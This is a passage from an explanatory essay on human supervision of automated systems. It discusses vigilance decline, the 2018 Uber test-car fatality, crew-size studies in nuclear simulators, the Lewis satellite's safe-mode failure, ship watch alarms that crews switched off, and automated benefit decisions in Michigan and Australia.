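A colleague also provides relief. Filling one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week. Five people can cover it by working 33.6 hours each, but four must work 42, three 56 and two 84, even if nobody takes a holiday or falls ill. The Buncefield supervisors worked up to 84 hours in a week. Breaks within a shift also require a second person. The Zurich controllers took theirs at night by leaving a colleague to work alone, and proposals to let one airline pilot fly the cruise while the other rests involve the same trade-off.

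### Watching for something that rarely happens

The classic experiments on watching date from the 1940s, when Britain's Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators were missing submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a blank clock face for two hours. Its pointer moved one step every second but occasionally jumped two, and they had to report each double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half-hour. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show this decline. Bainbridge relied on this work in her argument about monitoring.

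Later research changed the explanation more than the finding. People asked to rate dull tasks reported considerable effort and stress, whereas psychologists had often assumed that such tasks simply let alertness sink. Watching a quiet screen is tiring, and a manager who sees someone sitting still may wrongly conclude that the person could take on a second job.

People who supervise a reliable automated system tend to check it less than they should, which psychologists call automation complacency. Unlike the decline that Mackworth measured, it comes from trust in the machine and can be present from the first minute. Studies have found it in simulated industrial plants and in air traffic control. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) summarises findings that people are worse at detecting failures in systems that seldom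 fail, and less complacent when their task is simple. Improving the automation or giving its supervisor extra duties could therefore make a failure harder to catch.

### One operator in the test car

On 18 March 2018, shortly before 10 p.m., a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's experimental driving system, had one operator behind the wheel, who was supposed to be ready to take over.

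Uber had put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat, while the other sat beside them with a laptop and noted anything unusual. In September and October 2017, Uber merged the two jobs. It told the investigators that a new tablet had made the notes simple enough for one person, and that the change allowed it to run more test cars. The NTSB accepted that the tablet had simplified the notes, but the remaining operator still had more to do than before and sometimes had to look away from the road to do it.

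Volvo had built the car with a system that could warn a driver about a pedestrian and brake automatically, but Uber had it switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so they could have misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber's replacement was weaker in some respects. When it detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent braking. After that, it would brake hard only if doing so could prevent the collision entirely. Uber was relying on the operator to see the danger first, and the system did not alert the operator when the one-second delay began.

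| Seconds before impact | Uber's driving system | The operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian about 350 feet ahead, and the software classes her as a vehicle | Is looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | The classification switches between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Is looking down |
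| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and begins the one-second pause | Is looking down |
| About 1 | The pause continues | Looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the system plans to slow down gradually | Is looking at the road |
| 0.02 | The system disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 mph. The software had tracked her throughout, but each time it reclassified her it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators said they routinely encountered them.

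An attentive operator would probably have avoided the collision or at least reduced its force. The car came out of a bend 3.9 seconds before impact, when the woman was in the neighbouring lane. It could still have stopped in time if the operator had braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds. Volvo simulated how its own system would have responded, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The system would have sounded a warning 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car missed the woman in 17 of 20 simulated variations of her movements and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

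The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. A camera in the car showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. She told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's data showed no such use. The NTSB ruled out fatigue, impairment and inexperience. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received a performance award a few months before.

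Safety analysts usually assume a 0.1 chance of failure. When a danger lasts only a few seconds, someone who looks away 34% of the time has a higher chance of failure than that, even without counting mistakes in diagnosis or braking. If a second person had looked away equally often and at unrelated times, both would have been looking away at once about 12% of the time.

It is less clear that a second person would have seen the woman in time. Under the old arrangement, the passenger's main task was taking notes on a laptop. To stop the car short of her, the passenger would have had to notice her, shout and get the driver to brake within 1.9 seconds of the car leaving the bend. A slightly later warning could still have reduced the speed of the impact. The passenger might have done more good earlier in the evening, because few people would stream a show at work beside a colleague. The NTSB similarly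 described the second operator as both another observer and a reminder of the driver's responsibilities.

### The operator or the arrangement

The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. It also listed the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2023 the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

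The case against the operator is strong. Uber had trained her for at least three weeks and prohibited phones at the wheel. She put the phone in place before the drive began, so looking at it was a decision rather than a lapse of attention late in a dull shift. The NTSB called her longest look away "a clear example of deliberate engagement in visual distraction". Mackworth's volunteers were trying to watch, so his results do not excuse what she did.

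The case against Uber is that it relied on a kind of monitoring that people are known to do badly, then removed safeguards that might have compensated. The NTSB called prolonged visual distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and found that removing the second operator had made poor oversight more harmful. The operator's choice does not explain why the car's factory automatic emergency braking was disabled, or why nobody had noticed her using a phone on earlier trips, if she did.

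Much of the disagreement is about what another operator would have done in her place. If nearly all of Uber's operators watched the road, her conduct was exceptional and the arrangement might have been tolerable with someone else at the wheel. If many were using phones, Uber had designed a job that people were not doing, and replacing one operator would have changed little.

Uber could have used its camera recordings to find out how common phone use was among its operators. Its managers rarely reviewed them, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained nine. She was therefore not the only one, but a few checks, mostly prompted by complaints, cannot show how many others did the same. Uber could have reviewed a random sample of trips before merging the two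 jobs, at very little cost.

It is reasonable to hold the operator responsible for watching a show and still conclude that Uber should have expected some operators to do it. Uber's later changes support that conclusion. When it resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car, kept Volvo's warning and braking systems on, and limited its test cars to 25 mph. A new camera system sent an alert to the car and a report to a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds.

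### Smaller crews in simulated nuclear accidents

The Tempe operator had too little to do for most of the drive, but a lone supervisor can also have too much to do within seconds of an alarm. Hallbert and colleagues cite research in which performance suffered most when workload jumped from low to high. Their own experiments, which varied crew size, are the Finnish and Norwegian studies that Brabazon and Conlin reviewed.

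Eight crews from the Loviisa nuclear power station in Finland took part. Four worked in the station's training simulator, which has a conventional control room with separate instruments spread over a large area. The other four worked in a laboratory at Halden, Norway, where operators sat close together at computer screens around a shared overview display. Both simulators ran a model of the Loviisa plant. A full crew in either room had four people: a supervisor, a reactor operator, a turbine operator and an extra licensed operator to assist. The small crew had three people in the conventional room and two in the computerised one, where the supervisor also had to do an operator's job.

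Each crew faced five accidents, lasting from one hour to two and a half:

- a burst tube in a steam generator, with a fire in the turbine hall and a valve stuck open
- a leak of reactor coolant that also disabled some of the instruments
- a total loss of the water supply to the steam generators
- a loss of outside electrical power, with a valve stuck open
- a steam generator filling with too much water

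The researchers paused the simulator at intervals. During each pause, the operators answered 18 questions about which readings had changed or were about to change, and rated their own workload. Observers scored teamwork during the accidents and overall performance at the end.

| Control room | Crew | Observers' rating of performance | Awareness of the plant's state | Workload |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
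| Conventional | 4 | Good | High | Lowest |
| Conventional | 3 | Clearly the worst | Fell and did not recover | Higher than for the crew of 4 early in the accident |
| Computerised | 4 | Good | Fell furthest, then recovered | High |
| Computerised | 2 | Slightly the best | High | Highest, but not significantly above the crew of 4 |

Removing one person from the conventional control room clearly harmed the crew's performance, but observers detected no harm when the crew in the computerised room at Halden was cut from four to two. The two-person crews there also kept better track of the plant than the four-person crews, whose answers about it were, at the worst moment, only slightly better than chance. Hallbert and colleagues had not expected the larger crews to do so badly on awareness, and suggest that the Halden room suited a smaller crew.

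Other results favour the larger crews. When the researchers scored specific tasks, large and small crews did equally well on the critical ones, but the large crews were better at cooling the plant down and stabilising it afterwards. This advantage did not depend significantly on the type of room. The small crews seem to have coped by dropping work they considered less urgent, so the difference would not have appeared in a test that ended once the immediate danger had passed.

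Most of the extra work in small crews fell on the control room supervisor. Supervisors who also had to act as operators reported the highest workload of anyone in the study. They said it was hard to keep an overview while working the controls, and they also had to deal with calls from the authorities and plant management. Sometimes the other operator left to check something, and the supervisor was alone. A one-person crew has these problems all the time.

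The study is too small to settle how many people a computerised control room needs. Each combination of crew size and room had only two crews, so one unusually good pair of crews could have changed the result. The analysis of the observers' ratings appears to treat each rating as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than eight crews can justify. The observers could also see how many people were in the room.

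The study also cannot show that the displays made the small crews effective, because the Halden simulator had more automation and its simulated plant responded more slowly. Steam generators that lost their water supply took about twice as long to boil dry as in the conventional version. The pairs therefore had more time as well as better screens. However, they had trained on the unfamiliar equipment for only two and a half days, which may explain some of their high workload.

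The crews also knew that they were in a test and that something would go wrong. Their results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about handling an accident but almost none about noticing the first sign of one at 4 a.m. after weeks of quiet. A company that used the study to justify a crew of two would still need evidence about how well two people keep watch under those conditions.

### Two control posts in one

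Air traffic towers often combine posts when traffic is light and separate them when it builds up. On the evening of 29 January 2025, the tower at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport had combined its helicopter post with local control, the post that handles aircraft taking off and landing. At 8:48 p.m. an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional passenger jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from the airport. All 67 people on the two aircraft died (NTSB, *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026).

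AVweb's *NTSB Issues DCA Final Report* describes the period as busy and says that combining the posts increased the controller's workload and reduced awareness of the traffic. One controller was responsible for both aircraft, but the crews were still on separate frequencies and could not hear each other's transmissions. Another transmission blocked part of a message to the helicopter.

Investigators found that the tower had enough staff and that staffing levels alone did not cause the crash, according to KION, a California news station. But the NTSB listed the "high workload of the combined helicopter and local control positions" among the causes, because it had led the tower team to lose track of the situation and perform less well. Workload depended on how the tower divided the work as well as on how many controllers were on duty, so checking only the number of controllers that evening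 would not have revealed the problem.

NTSB's full investigation report, *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), lists the combining of posts as one of many safety issues. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had put a helicopter route too close to one runway's approach path and had failed to act on repeated warnings of a possible collision. It also relied heavily on pilots to see and avoid other aircraft. The helicopter's crew said they could see the jet, but investigators believe they were looking at a different aircraft.

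A separate helicopter controller would have had more time to notice that the two aircraft were converging and to question what the crew had seen. That might have prevented the collision, but the route would have left little room for error even with both posts filled. The evidence that workload contributed is stronger here than at Texas City, where nobody had measured how busy the board operator was that morning. A controller told investigators they had felt "overwhelmed", and the NTSB included workload in its formal finding on cause.

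Somebody also had to recognise that the traffic had become too heavy for one person. The tower's procedures gave its operations supervisor no guidance or tool for judging such risks as they developed, according to the NTSB staff presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (2026). The staff thought such a tool would have helped the supervisor identify and reduce the risks that night, and proposed a recommendation to the FAA. An overloaded controller is badly placed to make that judgement alone, because deciding to ask for help adds to the workload.

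## What the machine does when nobody answers

If the supervisor is overloaded, asleep or absent, the outcome depends on the system's fallback. Every system has one, even if no designer chose it. A tank whose alarm goes unanswered keeps filling, because nothing has stopped the pump.

| Fallback | Example | When it is safe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carry on | An autopilot keeps a ship on its heading | Nothing will need to change before someone returns |
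| Hold the present state | A drone hovers where it is | The system can hold for longer than anyone will be away |
| Stop | A train brakes to a standstill | Standing still needs no attention and endangers nobody else |
| Shut down in sequence | A nuclear reactor ends its chain reaction and keeps its cooling running | The equipment for every later step still works |
| Hand over | A standby computer or a second person takes control | The newcomer does not share the fault and has time to act |

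Stopping is simple, but it can shift the danger to somebody else, as when stalled robotaxis in San Francisco delayed an ambulance. Some processes become more dangerous if everything stops at once. A reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction ends, so the staff at Forsmark still needed electricity after the automatic shutdown. Handing the job to a backup fails if the fault goes with it, as happened with FirstEnergy's standby server.

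Holding uses up something, such as fuel or battery charge, so it has a time limit:

time the hold lasts ≥ longest absence + time needed to recover

Bainbridge based the choice of response on how easily and cheaply the process can be stopped and how quickly the failure develops. She recommended automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so a person or a machine has to keep it stable. If a process can run for several minutes without attention, a supervisor has time to work out what is wrong and shut it down by hand. For failures of intermediate speed, the supervisor can gain time with well-rehearsed manual responses. Failures that develop within seconds, as they can in some nuclear reactors, need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If no such response is possible and failure would be unacceptable, Bainbridge thought nobody should build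 the plant.

A staff cut can make a fallback unsafe even if the equipment stays the same. A process that can run safely on its own for five minutes while the supervisor thinks may not stay safe for the 40 minutes that someone on call needs to arrive.

### The Lewis spacecraft

In August 1997 NASA lost its Lewis satellite three days after launch. The contractor, TRW, had cut the ground crew to one shift because it trusted the satellite to hold itself steady overnight. NASA's *Lewis Spacecraft Mission Failure Investigation Board Final Report* (1998) describes how TRW came to rely on that fallback and why it failed.

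Lewis was part of an attempt to build satellites "faster, better, cheaper", with little government oversight. TRW won the contract in June 1994 for about $58 million and had two years to build and launch the satellite. The specification called for a safe mode that would keep the solar panels facing the sun for at least 72 hours without help from the ground.

NASA and TRW then agreed to change the launch rocket, and NASA asked for a longer working life in orbit. In March 1995 TRW said these changes would cost much more than it had estimated, and NASA replied with a formal letter urging it to stay within the budget. Around then, TRW decided to staff the control centre with a single shift. The mission needed only one image per working day, and the safe mode was supposed to keep the satellite safe the rest of the time. TRW's written proposal was so vague on this point that NASA's managers did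 not learn of the plan until after the satellite had failed.

Staffing for one image a day was reasonable for the routine mission, but the single shift also covered the first 30 days, the start-up period when controllers were still learning how the satellite behaved. During this time the satellite was in a temporary orbit 300 km up, where atmospheric drag is greater than at its intended height of 523 km. A radio-frequency conflict with a classified programme had also created a daily seven-hour gap in contact with the ground, compared with less than three hours in the original plan.

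The crew had little preparation for trouble. TRW had not bought a training simulator, because it expected the controllers to work beside the engineers testing the satellite. It later moved the testing from Virginia to California and left the controllers behind.

Lewis went into orbit on 23 August. At the first contact its backup processor was in control, for no known reason, and the crew could not play back the recorded data that might have shown the cause. On the morning of 25 August they switched back to the main processor. They then failed to make contact for two orbits, and when the satellite reappeared it was pointing 28 degrees away from the sun and had lost 43% of its battery charge. The crew put it into safe mode, watched it for four hours while the battery recharged, and stopped work for the night.

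The board gives the crew's rest period as about nine hours in one passage but says elsewhere that the satellite went untended for 12. The longer figure fits the events better, because the ground stations were out of contact for the first seven hours and the final failure began about four hours later, with the crew still away. By then the safe mode had been running for about 15 hours, roughly a fifth of the specified time.

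When the crew returned, Lewis was spinning with its panels almost edge-on to the sun, and 72% of the battery charge was gone. Contacts lasted only about five minutes each. By the next one, 82% was gone, and the crew had hurriedly planned three one-second thruster firings to slow the spin. Only the first worked, because they had addressed the other two commands incorrectly. Nobody heard from Lewis again, and it burned up in the atmosphere a month later.

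### How the safe mode became a spin

A book held shut with a rubber band shows the problem. It spins steadily when thrown flat like a frisbee or twirled about an axis parallel to its spine, but it starts to twist and tumble when flipped end over end. Most solid objects have three such axes: one that is easiest to turn the object about, one that is hardest, and one in between. A spin about the middle axis is unstable, and Lewis's safe mode pointed that axis at the sun.

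1. The satellite kept its panels facing the sun with short thruster firings. The thrusters were probably slightly unequal, so the firings gradually set it turning about the axis that pointed at the sun.
2. The one gyroscope that the safe mode used measured rotation about the other two axes only. The control system had no reading of this spin and did nothing to correct it.
3. As the spin grew, some of it turned into rotation about another axis, which the gyroscope did measure. The thrusters fired more and more to counter it.
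4. A separate rule disabled the thrusters if they fired for more than 225 milliseconds in any 61.4 seconds, which is less than 0.4% of the time. TRW had added it to save fuel and to prevent the thrusters from spinning the satellite by accident. The main thrusters shut off and the backup processor took over, but its thrusters also fired too much and shut off.
5. With nothing to control it, the satellite rolled over by up to 90 degrees and settled into a flat spin of about two turns a minute. The panels received almost no sunlight and the battery drained.

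The Lewis satellite went through three fallbacks in one night. It first held its position, then handed control to a backup while its spin was still unmeasured, and finally shut off its thrusters. Shutting them off would have been safer on a satellite that was stable without them.

TRW had tested the safe mode in a computer simulation for about twice the required 72 hours, and the satellite stayed stable throughout. The mathematics of spinning objects shows why this result meant so little. Call the satellite's resistance to turning about its three axes A, B and C, from smallest to largest. If it spins about the middle axis without correction, a small wobble grows exponentially at this rate:

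growth rate = spin rate × √[(B − A) × (C − B) ÷ (A × C)]

TRW's simulation began with no spin about the middle axis and left out the thruster imbalance that could cause such a spin. The wobble does not grow when the spin rate is zero, so running the simulation for longer would not have exposed the fault.

The engineers had adapted the simulation from an earlier satellite, which pointed a stable axis at the sun and measured rotation about all three axes. They also wrongly used the higher orbit planned for the mission. A further test with real hardware had the same omissions and lasted only 100 minutes. When investigators added unequal thrusters to the simulation after the loss, it closely reproduced what had happened in space. Designers of a similar commercial spacecraft found the same instability at about the time TRW was building Lewis, and they used more than one gyroscope to deal with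 it.

TRW had written the 72 hours as a requirement but treated it as a measured result, so a 12-hour absence seemed to leave a margin of 60 hours. According to the board, faith in the safe mode also led managers to neglect reviews, training and contingency planning, any of which might have revealed that it did not work. Trust in the untested safe mode thus made the crew's absence seem acceptable and a test seem less necessary. A useful test would have included the low orbit and unequal thrusters and run for at least as long as the crew planned to be away.

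The board concluded that poor monitoring had made the design flaw fatal. That is probably right, but a second shift might not have saved the satellite, because it would have had the same brief contacts and lack of training. But it would have had about four hours of intermittent contact before the flat spin began, and more battery charge afterwards. The crew could also have declared an emergency on 25 August, which would have brought in extra people and ground stations.

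### Checking that someone is awake

An automated system can start its fallback only when it has some sign that its supervisor is absent. In a control room, that sign may be an unanswered alarm. But a train or ship can travel for hours without raising an alarm, so railways and shipping companies use devices that check on the person directly.

The older railway device is the dead man's handle or pedal, which the driver has to keep pressed. If the driver lets go, the brakes come on. But a driver who collapses onto the pedal may hold it down, so many trains have a vigilance control. If the driver does not touch the controls for a set interval, often about a minute, a light or buzzer comes on. The driver then has a few seconds to press or release a button or pedal before the train brakes to a stop. A drowsy driver who has done this thousands of times may respond out of habit, without properly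 waking up.

Stopping a train works even if the driver is alone, because signals normally keep other trains from running into it. A ship without power drifts with the wind and current, so the equivalent device at sea calls another person. *Performance Standards for a Bridge Navigational Watch Alarm System (BNWAS)* (2002), from the United Nations' shipping agency, the IMO, sets out the stages in which the alarm calls for help.

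| Stage | When it begins | Whom it is meant to reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flashing light on the bridge | 3 to 12 minutes after the last reset, as the master chooses | The officer on watch |
| Alarm on the bridge | 15 seconds later | The officer on watch |
| Alarm elsewhere in the ship | 15 seconds later | The master or a backup officer |
| Alarm in further places | 90 seconds later | Other crew who can take corrective action |

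On a large ship the last delay can be up to three minutes, to give the master or backup officer time to reach the bridge. A cargo ship may sound the last two alarms together. The officer can reset the timer only from parts of the bridge with a proper view outside. Holding the button down does not delay the next warning, which avoids the problem with the pedal.

With the interval at its longest setting, twelve and a half minutes can pass before the alarm reaches anyone else, and a ship travelling at 16 knots covers 3.3 nautical miles in that time. At the shortest setting, the ship covers less than one nautical mile, but an officer using a reset button might have to press it 80 times in a four-hour watch instead of 20.

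The system does not slow the ship or turn it away from danger, so the last two stages help only if someone else aboard can hear the alarm, reach the bridge and take over. When the master is on watch, the alarm has to sound for another officer, because an alarm in the master's cabin is useless. On a ship with a crew of one, every stage could work as specified and the ship could still run aground.

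### Alarms that the crew had switched off

The cargo ship BBC Marmara had 12 people aboard when it ran aground on a Scottish island in July 2021. *The grounding of the general cargo vessel BBC Marmara* (2023), from Britain's marine accident investigator, MAIB, reports that the second officer was alone on the bridge, with no lookout and the watch alarm disabled. He had been drinking with crewmates after one of them learned of a death in the family. An autopilot was steering the ship on a fixed heading and would keep doing so unless someone intervened.

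At 02:48 the ship's recorder picked up loud snoring. An alarm on the electronic chart sounded at 03:30, and two minutes later the ship hit the island at 11.2 knots. If the watch alarm had been on and the officer had reset it just before falling asleep, it would have sounded for the master or a backup officer by about 03:01, half an hour before the grounding. The officer might have woken at the first warning, reset the alarm and dozed off again. If the alarm had reached the master, he could probably have answered it, since he went to the bridge immediately after the impact.

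The coastguard was another safeguard. Its tracking system had raised an alert at 02:37, but the person on watch saw that the ship was heading back towards the recommended route and took no action. The staff then became busy with a rescue.

The alarm on this ship was often off. Investigators found that the crew considered it "an inconvenient distraction", according to The Maritime Executive's *Watch Officer Was Sleeping and Likely Drunk as Cargo Ship Grounds*. The ship's log falsely recorded a lookout on the bridge, so a manager ashore who checked it would have thought a second person was on watch.

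MAIB's *Circumvention of navigational safeguards* (2023) puts this accident in a wider pattern. Since the alarms first became mandatory in June 2009, the agency had completed 81 investigations of collisions, groundings and similar accidents. In 20 of them, an officer had been keeping watch alone at night or in poor visibility, the crew had disabled the alarm, or both. The figure combines two problems and covers only ships that had accidents, so it doesn't show how common disabled alarms are. The agency's convincing explanation for the habit is that crews found the alarm a nuisance, particularly when it required a separate button press, and often kept its key or code on the bridge.

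One remedy is to let ordinary use of the bridge equipment, or a movement sensor, reset the timer. This removes much of the annoyance that leads crews to disable the alarm. It may also weaken the check, since moving about is poor evidence that someone is watching where the ship is going.

Keeping the key from the crew can also leave them unable to turn the alarm on. IMO's standard lets only the master switch it on or off. In May 2025 the container ship NCL Salten ran aground a few metres from a house near Trondheim, Norway. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset*, the captain had left the alarm off and taken the key when his watch ended at midnight, so nobody else could turn it on. He told the court that he had forgotten the alarm because he was preoccupied with a cargo problem, and he received a 30-day suspended sentence, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kapteinen dømt til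 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset*. His lawyer argued that the ship was going so fast that it might have grounded even with the alarm on.

IMO's original standard allowed an automatic mode that turned the alarm on whenever the autopilot was engaged, which would have made forgetting to turn it on less likely. But the mode also turned the alarm off when the autopilot was not engaged, and IMO later advised ships not to use it. According to Lloyd's Register, which inspects and certifies ships, regulators had concluded that the mode was incompatible with the international convention on safety at sea.

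Alarms that sound only on the bridge may not be enough if the officer there is asleep. On the cargo ship Kairit in October 2024, the chief officer fell asleep in his chair after sending a crewmate on a safety check. The *MV Kairit Final Safety Investigation Report* (2025), by Malta's marine investigators (MSIU), says that the master came up at 06:50 to find alarms ringing and the officer still asleep. The watch alarm was off, so it had not called the master to the bridge. The ship was 1.5 nautical miles off course and heading for the Danish coast, but the master corrected the course in time.

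Even a working watch alarm cannot show that the person pressing the button is paying attention. On 10 March 2025 the container ship Solong hit an anchored tanker off the English coast, killing one of its own crew, Mark Pernia. The master, Vladimir Motin, was the only officer on watch. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison for manslaughter and said that he had routinely sailed without the watch alarm, but made no finding that using it would have prevented the collision (Baker, 2026, *R v Vladimir Motin*).

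The ship had been on a collision course for more than half an hour, according to Baker (2026) in the related civil case *MS "Solong" Schiffahrtsgesellschaft mbH & Co KG & Anor v Samskip Multimodal*. If Motin had been asleep or away from the bridge that whole time, a working alarm would have sounded for someone else well before the impact. If he was awake but not keeping a lookout, he could have reset the alarm every few minutes and still hit the tanker.

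## Automated government decisions without caseworkers

In two government benefit systems, if a person did not answer a letter, the software could record a fraud or a debt against them and start collecting the money. Caseworkers had previously looked into such cases before anyone had to pay.

### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency switched on the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which, among other jobs, looked for people who had claimed unemployment benefits fraudulently. The agency had recently cut about a third of its staff. Wyant (2012), in *Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency set to layoff 432 employees*, reported that about 800 people would remain, and that in August the agency had answered fewer than one in ten of over a million calls to its customer service lines. The article attributed the layoffs to falling unemployment.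 It also mentioned a $69 million upgrade to the agency's phone and computer system, but did not give that as a reason for them, so the layoffs are weak evidence of a plan to replace investigators. The design of MiDAS is better evidence. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan set out how a case could run from start to finish without a person:

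1. MiDAS found a mismatch between the wages an employer had reported and the benefits a person had claimed.
2. It sent the person a questionnaire, with 10 days to reply online or 14 by post.
3. If no reply came, it concluded that the person had deliberately deceived the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same conclusion, even if the person also said that any mistake was unintentional.
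4. It issued the finding, usually at night, and the person had 30 days to appeal.
5. It then demanded the overpaid benefits with interest, plus a penalty of two to four times the overpayment.
6. If the person did not pay, it had their tax refunds diverted, and the agency could take part of their wages.

Caseworkers used to be involved at the third step. The older questionnaires had room for handwritten answers, and staff had to judge whether someone had meant to cheat. MiDAS had no way to judge intent. The agency's consultants, CSG Government Solutions, had advised having the software recommend a decision and an examiner review it. But CSG also wanted examiners to get a manager's approval before overruling the software, and urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Even with examiners, these changes would have made it easier to agree with the software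 than to overrule it.

Many of the mismatches arose because MiDAS divided a quarter's wages equally among its 13 weeks. It did this because employers often reported wages by the quarter, while people claimed benefits by the week. Kevin Grifka, an electrician, earned $9,407.13 in early 2014 before losing his job. Averaged over the quarter, that was about $724 a week, so he appeared to have been working while he collected benefits. The state demanded nearly $13,000 and took his tax refund of about $8,500, but later returned the money. According to Bridge Magazine, his lawyers argued that anyone who had looked at the file would have seen the error.

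MiDAS also reviewed claims going back to 2007, and it sent many of its questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped using. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013. The questionnaire reached her account in May 2014, and a year later MiDAS found that she owed $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting the agency's emails and ignoring letters in her account because she was no longer claiming benefits. That weakens her complaint that she had no notice, but the agency should have expected former claimants to ignore its messages. As with the emails at Knight Capital, the recipients had no reason to read them.

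The agency sometimes had evidence that a warning had not arrived. The post office returned as undeliverable several letters the agency had sent to another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. MiDAS had no step for responding to returned mail, and the state went on taking money from her.

### What the error rates measured

Reviewers calculated several error rates for MiDAS from different sets of cases. The best-known rate, 93%, comes from a partial review, which Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) breaks down. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reports the Auditor General's figure for appeals. The agency gave its final results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

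| Findings that failed | What reviewers counted | What to keep in mind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 92% | Fraud findings that people appealed and judges did not uphold | Includes findings that judges changed or sent back, and leaves out everyone who did not appeal |
| 93% | 20,965 of the 22,427 computer-made findings that the agency had rechecked by the end of 2016 | Covers fewer than half of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged |
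| 85% | 40,195 findings by the computer alone, in the final review | Leaves out findings that people had appealed |
| 44% | 22,589 findings that the computer started and an investigator then handled | Leaves out findings that people had appealed |

The last two rows together come to about 44,000 reversals among 62,784 findings, or 70%. Some people still owed money after a reversal. The agency said that in most reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Someone overpaid $7,000 because of a mistake owed $7,000, but a fraud finding could raise the debt to $35,000.

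### Australia's averaged debts

Australia's Department of Human Services used a scheme popularly known as Robodebt to recover welfare overpayments. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Taskforce establishment and inquiry outcomes*. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with legal powers, reported on it in 2023. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, from the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), reproduces the commission's overview, which compares the scheme with the department's earlier practice.

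| Step | Before Robodebt | Under Robodebt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare records | A computer compares the income people declared with tax office data | The same |
| Choose cases | About 20,000 files a year, those with the largest discrepancies and the likeliest overpayments | 866,857 possible overpayments from three tax years, with later years added afterwards |
| Investigate | A compliance officer checks the file, contacts the recipient and, if necessary, gets pay details from employers | The recipient has to explain the discrepancy online |
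| If the recipient cannot explain it | The officer can still get the details from employers | The system averages the employer's total and calculates a debt |
| Collect | The department recovers the debt that the officer established | The department cuts current benefits, takes tax refunds or sends debt collectors, and may add a 10% penalty |

Averaging was unsuitable because Australian law based benefits on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost the job and claimed benefits, correctly reporting no income. If the employer had entered the whole year as the period of work, the system would attribute A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights. It would then treat A$1,000 as undeclared income in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits.

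Recipients now had to prove otherwise. Some reviews went back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had closed or would not help. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people to respond online, because the expected savings depended on using fewer staff. People who logged on and confirmed their employer's annual figure received no warning that the system would average it.

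In trials during 2015, only about 40% of people made contact, so officials had good reason to expect that most debts would be based on averages. The department fully launched the online system in September 2016 and began sending 20,000 letters a week, as many cases as its officers had previously reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017, it had raised debts based on averages against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. Some of these debts may have been correct, since an average could occasionally give the right answer.

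### From leads to decisions

A data match can be useful even if it is usually wrong. In Michigan's final review, about 15 of every 100 fraud findings made by the computer alone held up. If the agency had treated those matches as leads, caseworkers would have had to check about seven files to find each fraud, which might have been worth the time. Instead, the agency treated them as decisions, making nearly six wrong findings for every right one and punishing people for the computer's mistakes.

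Both systems detected a discrepancy and acted on it without anyone diagnosing the cause, which could be fraud, an honest mistake, or wages earned in a different week.

Caseworkers also limited the number of cases. Australian officers could review only about 20,000 files a year, so the department picked the most promising ones. The Royal Commission thought these reviews had probably already found most of the money people owed. Extending the same match to hundreds of thousands of weaker leads would therefore have produced a higher rate of false alarms, even if the calculation had been sound.

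### Appeals as the last check

Once the caseworker had gone, an appeal was often the first occasion when anyone had to examine the evidence. How well appeals protect people depends on two quantities:

share of wrong decisions corrected = share that people appeal × share of those appeals that succeed

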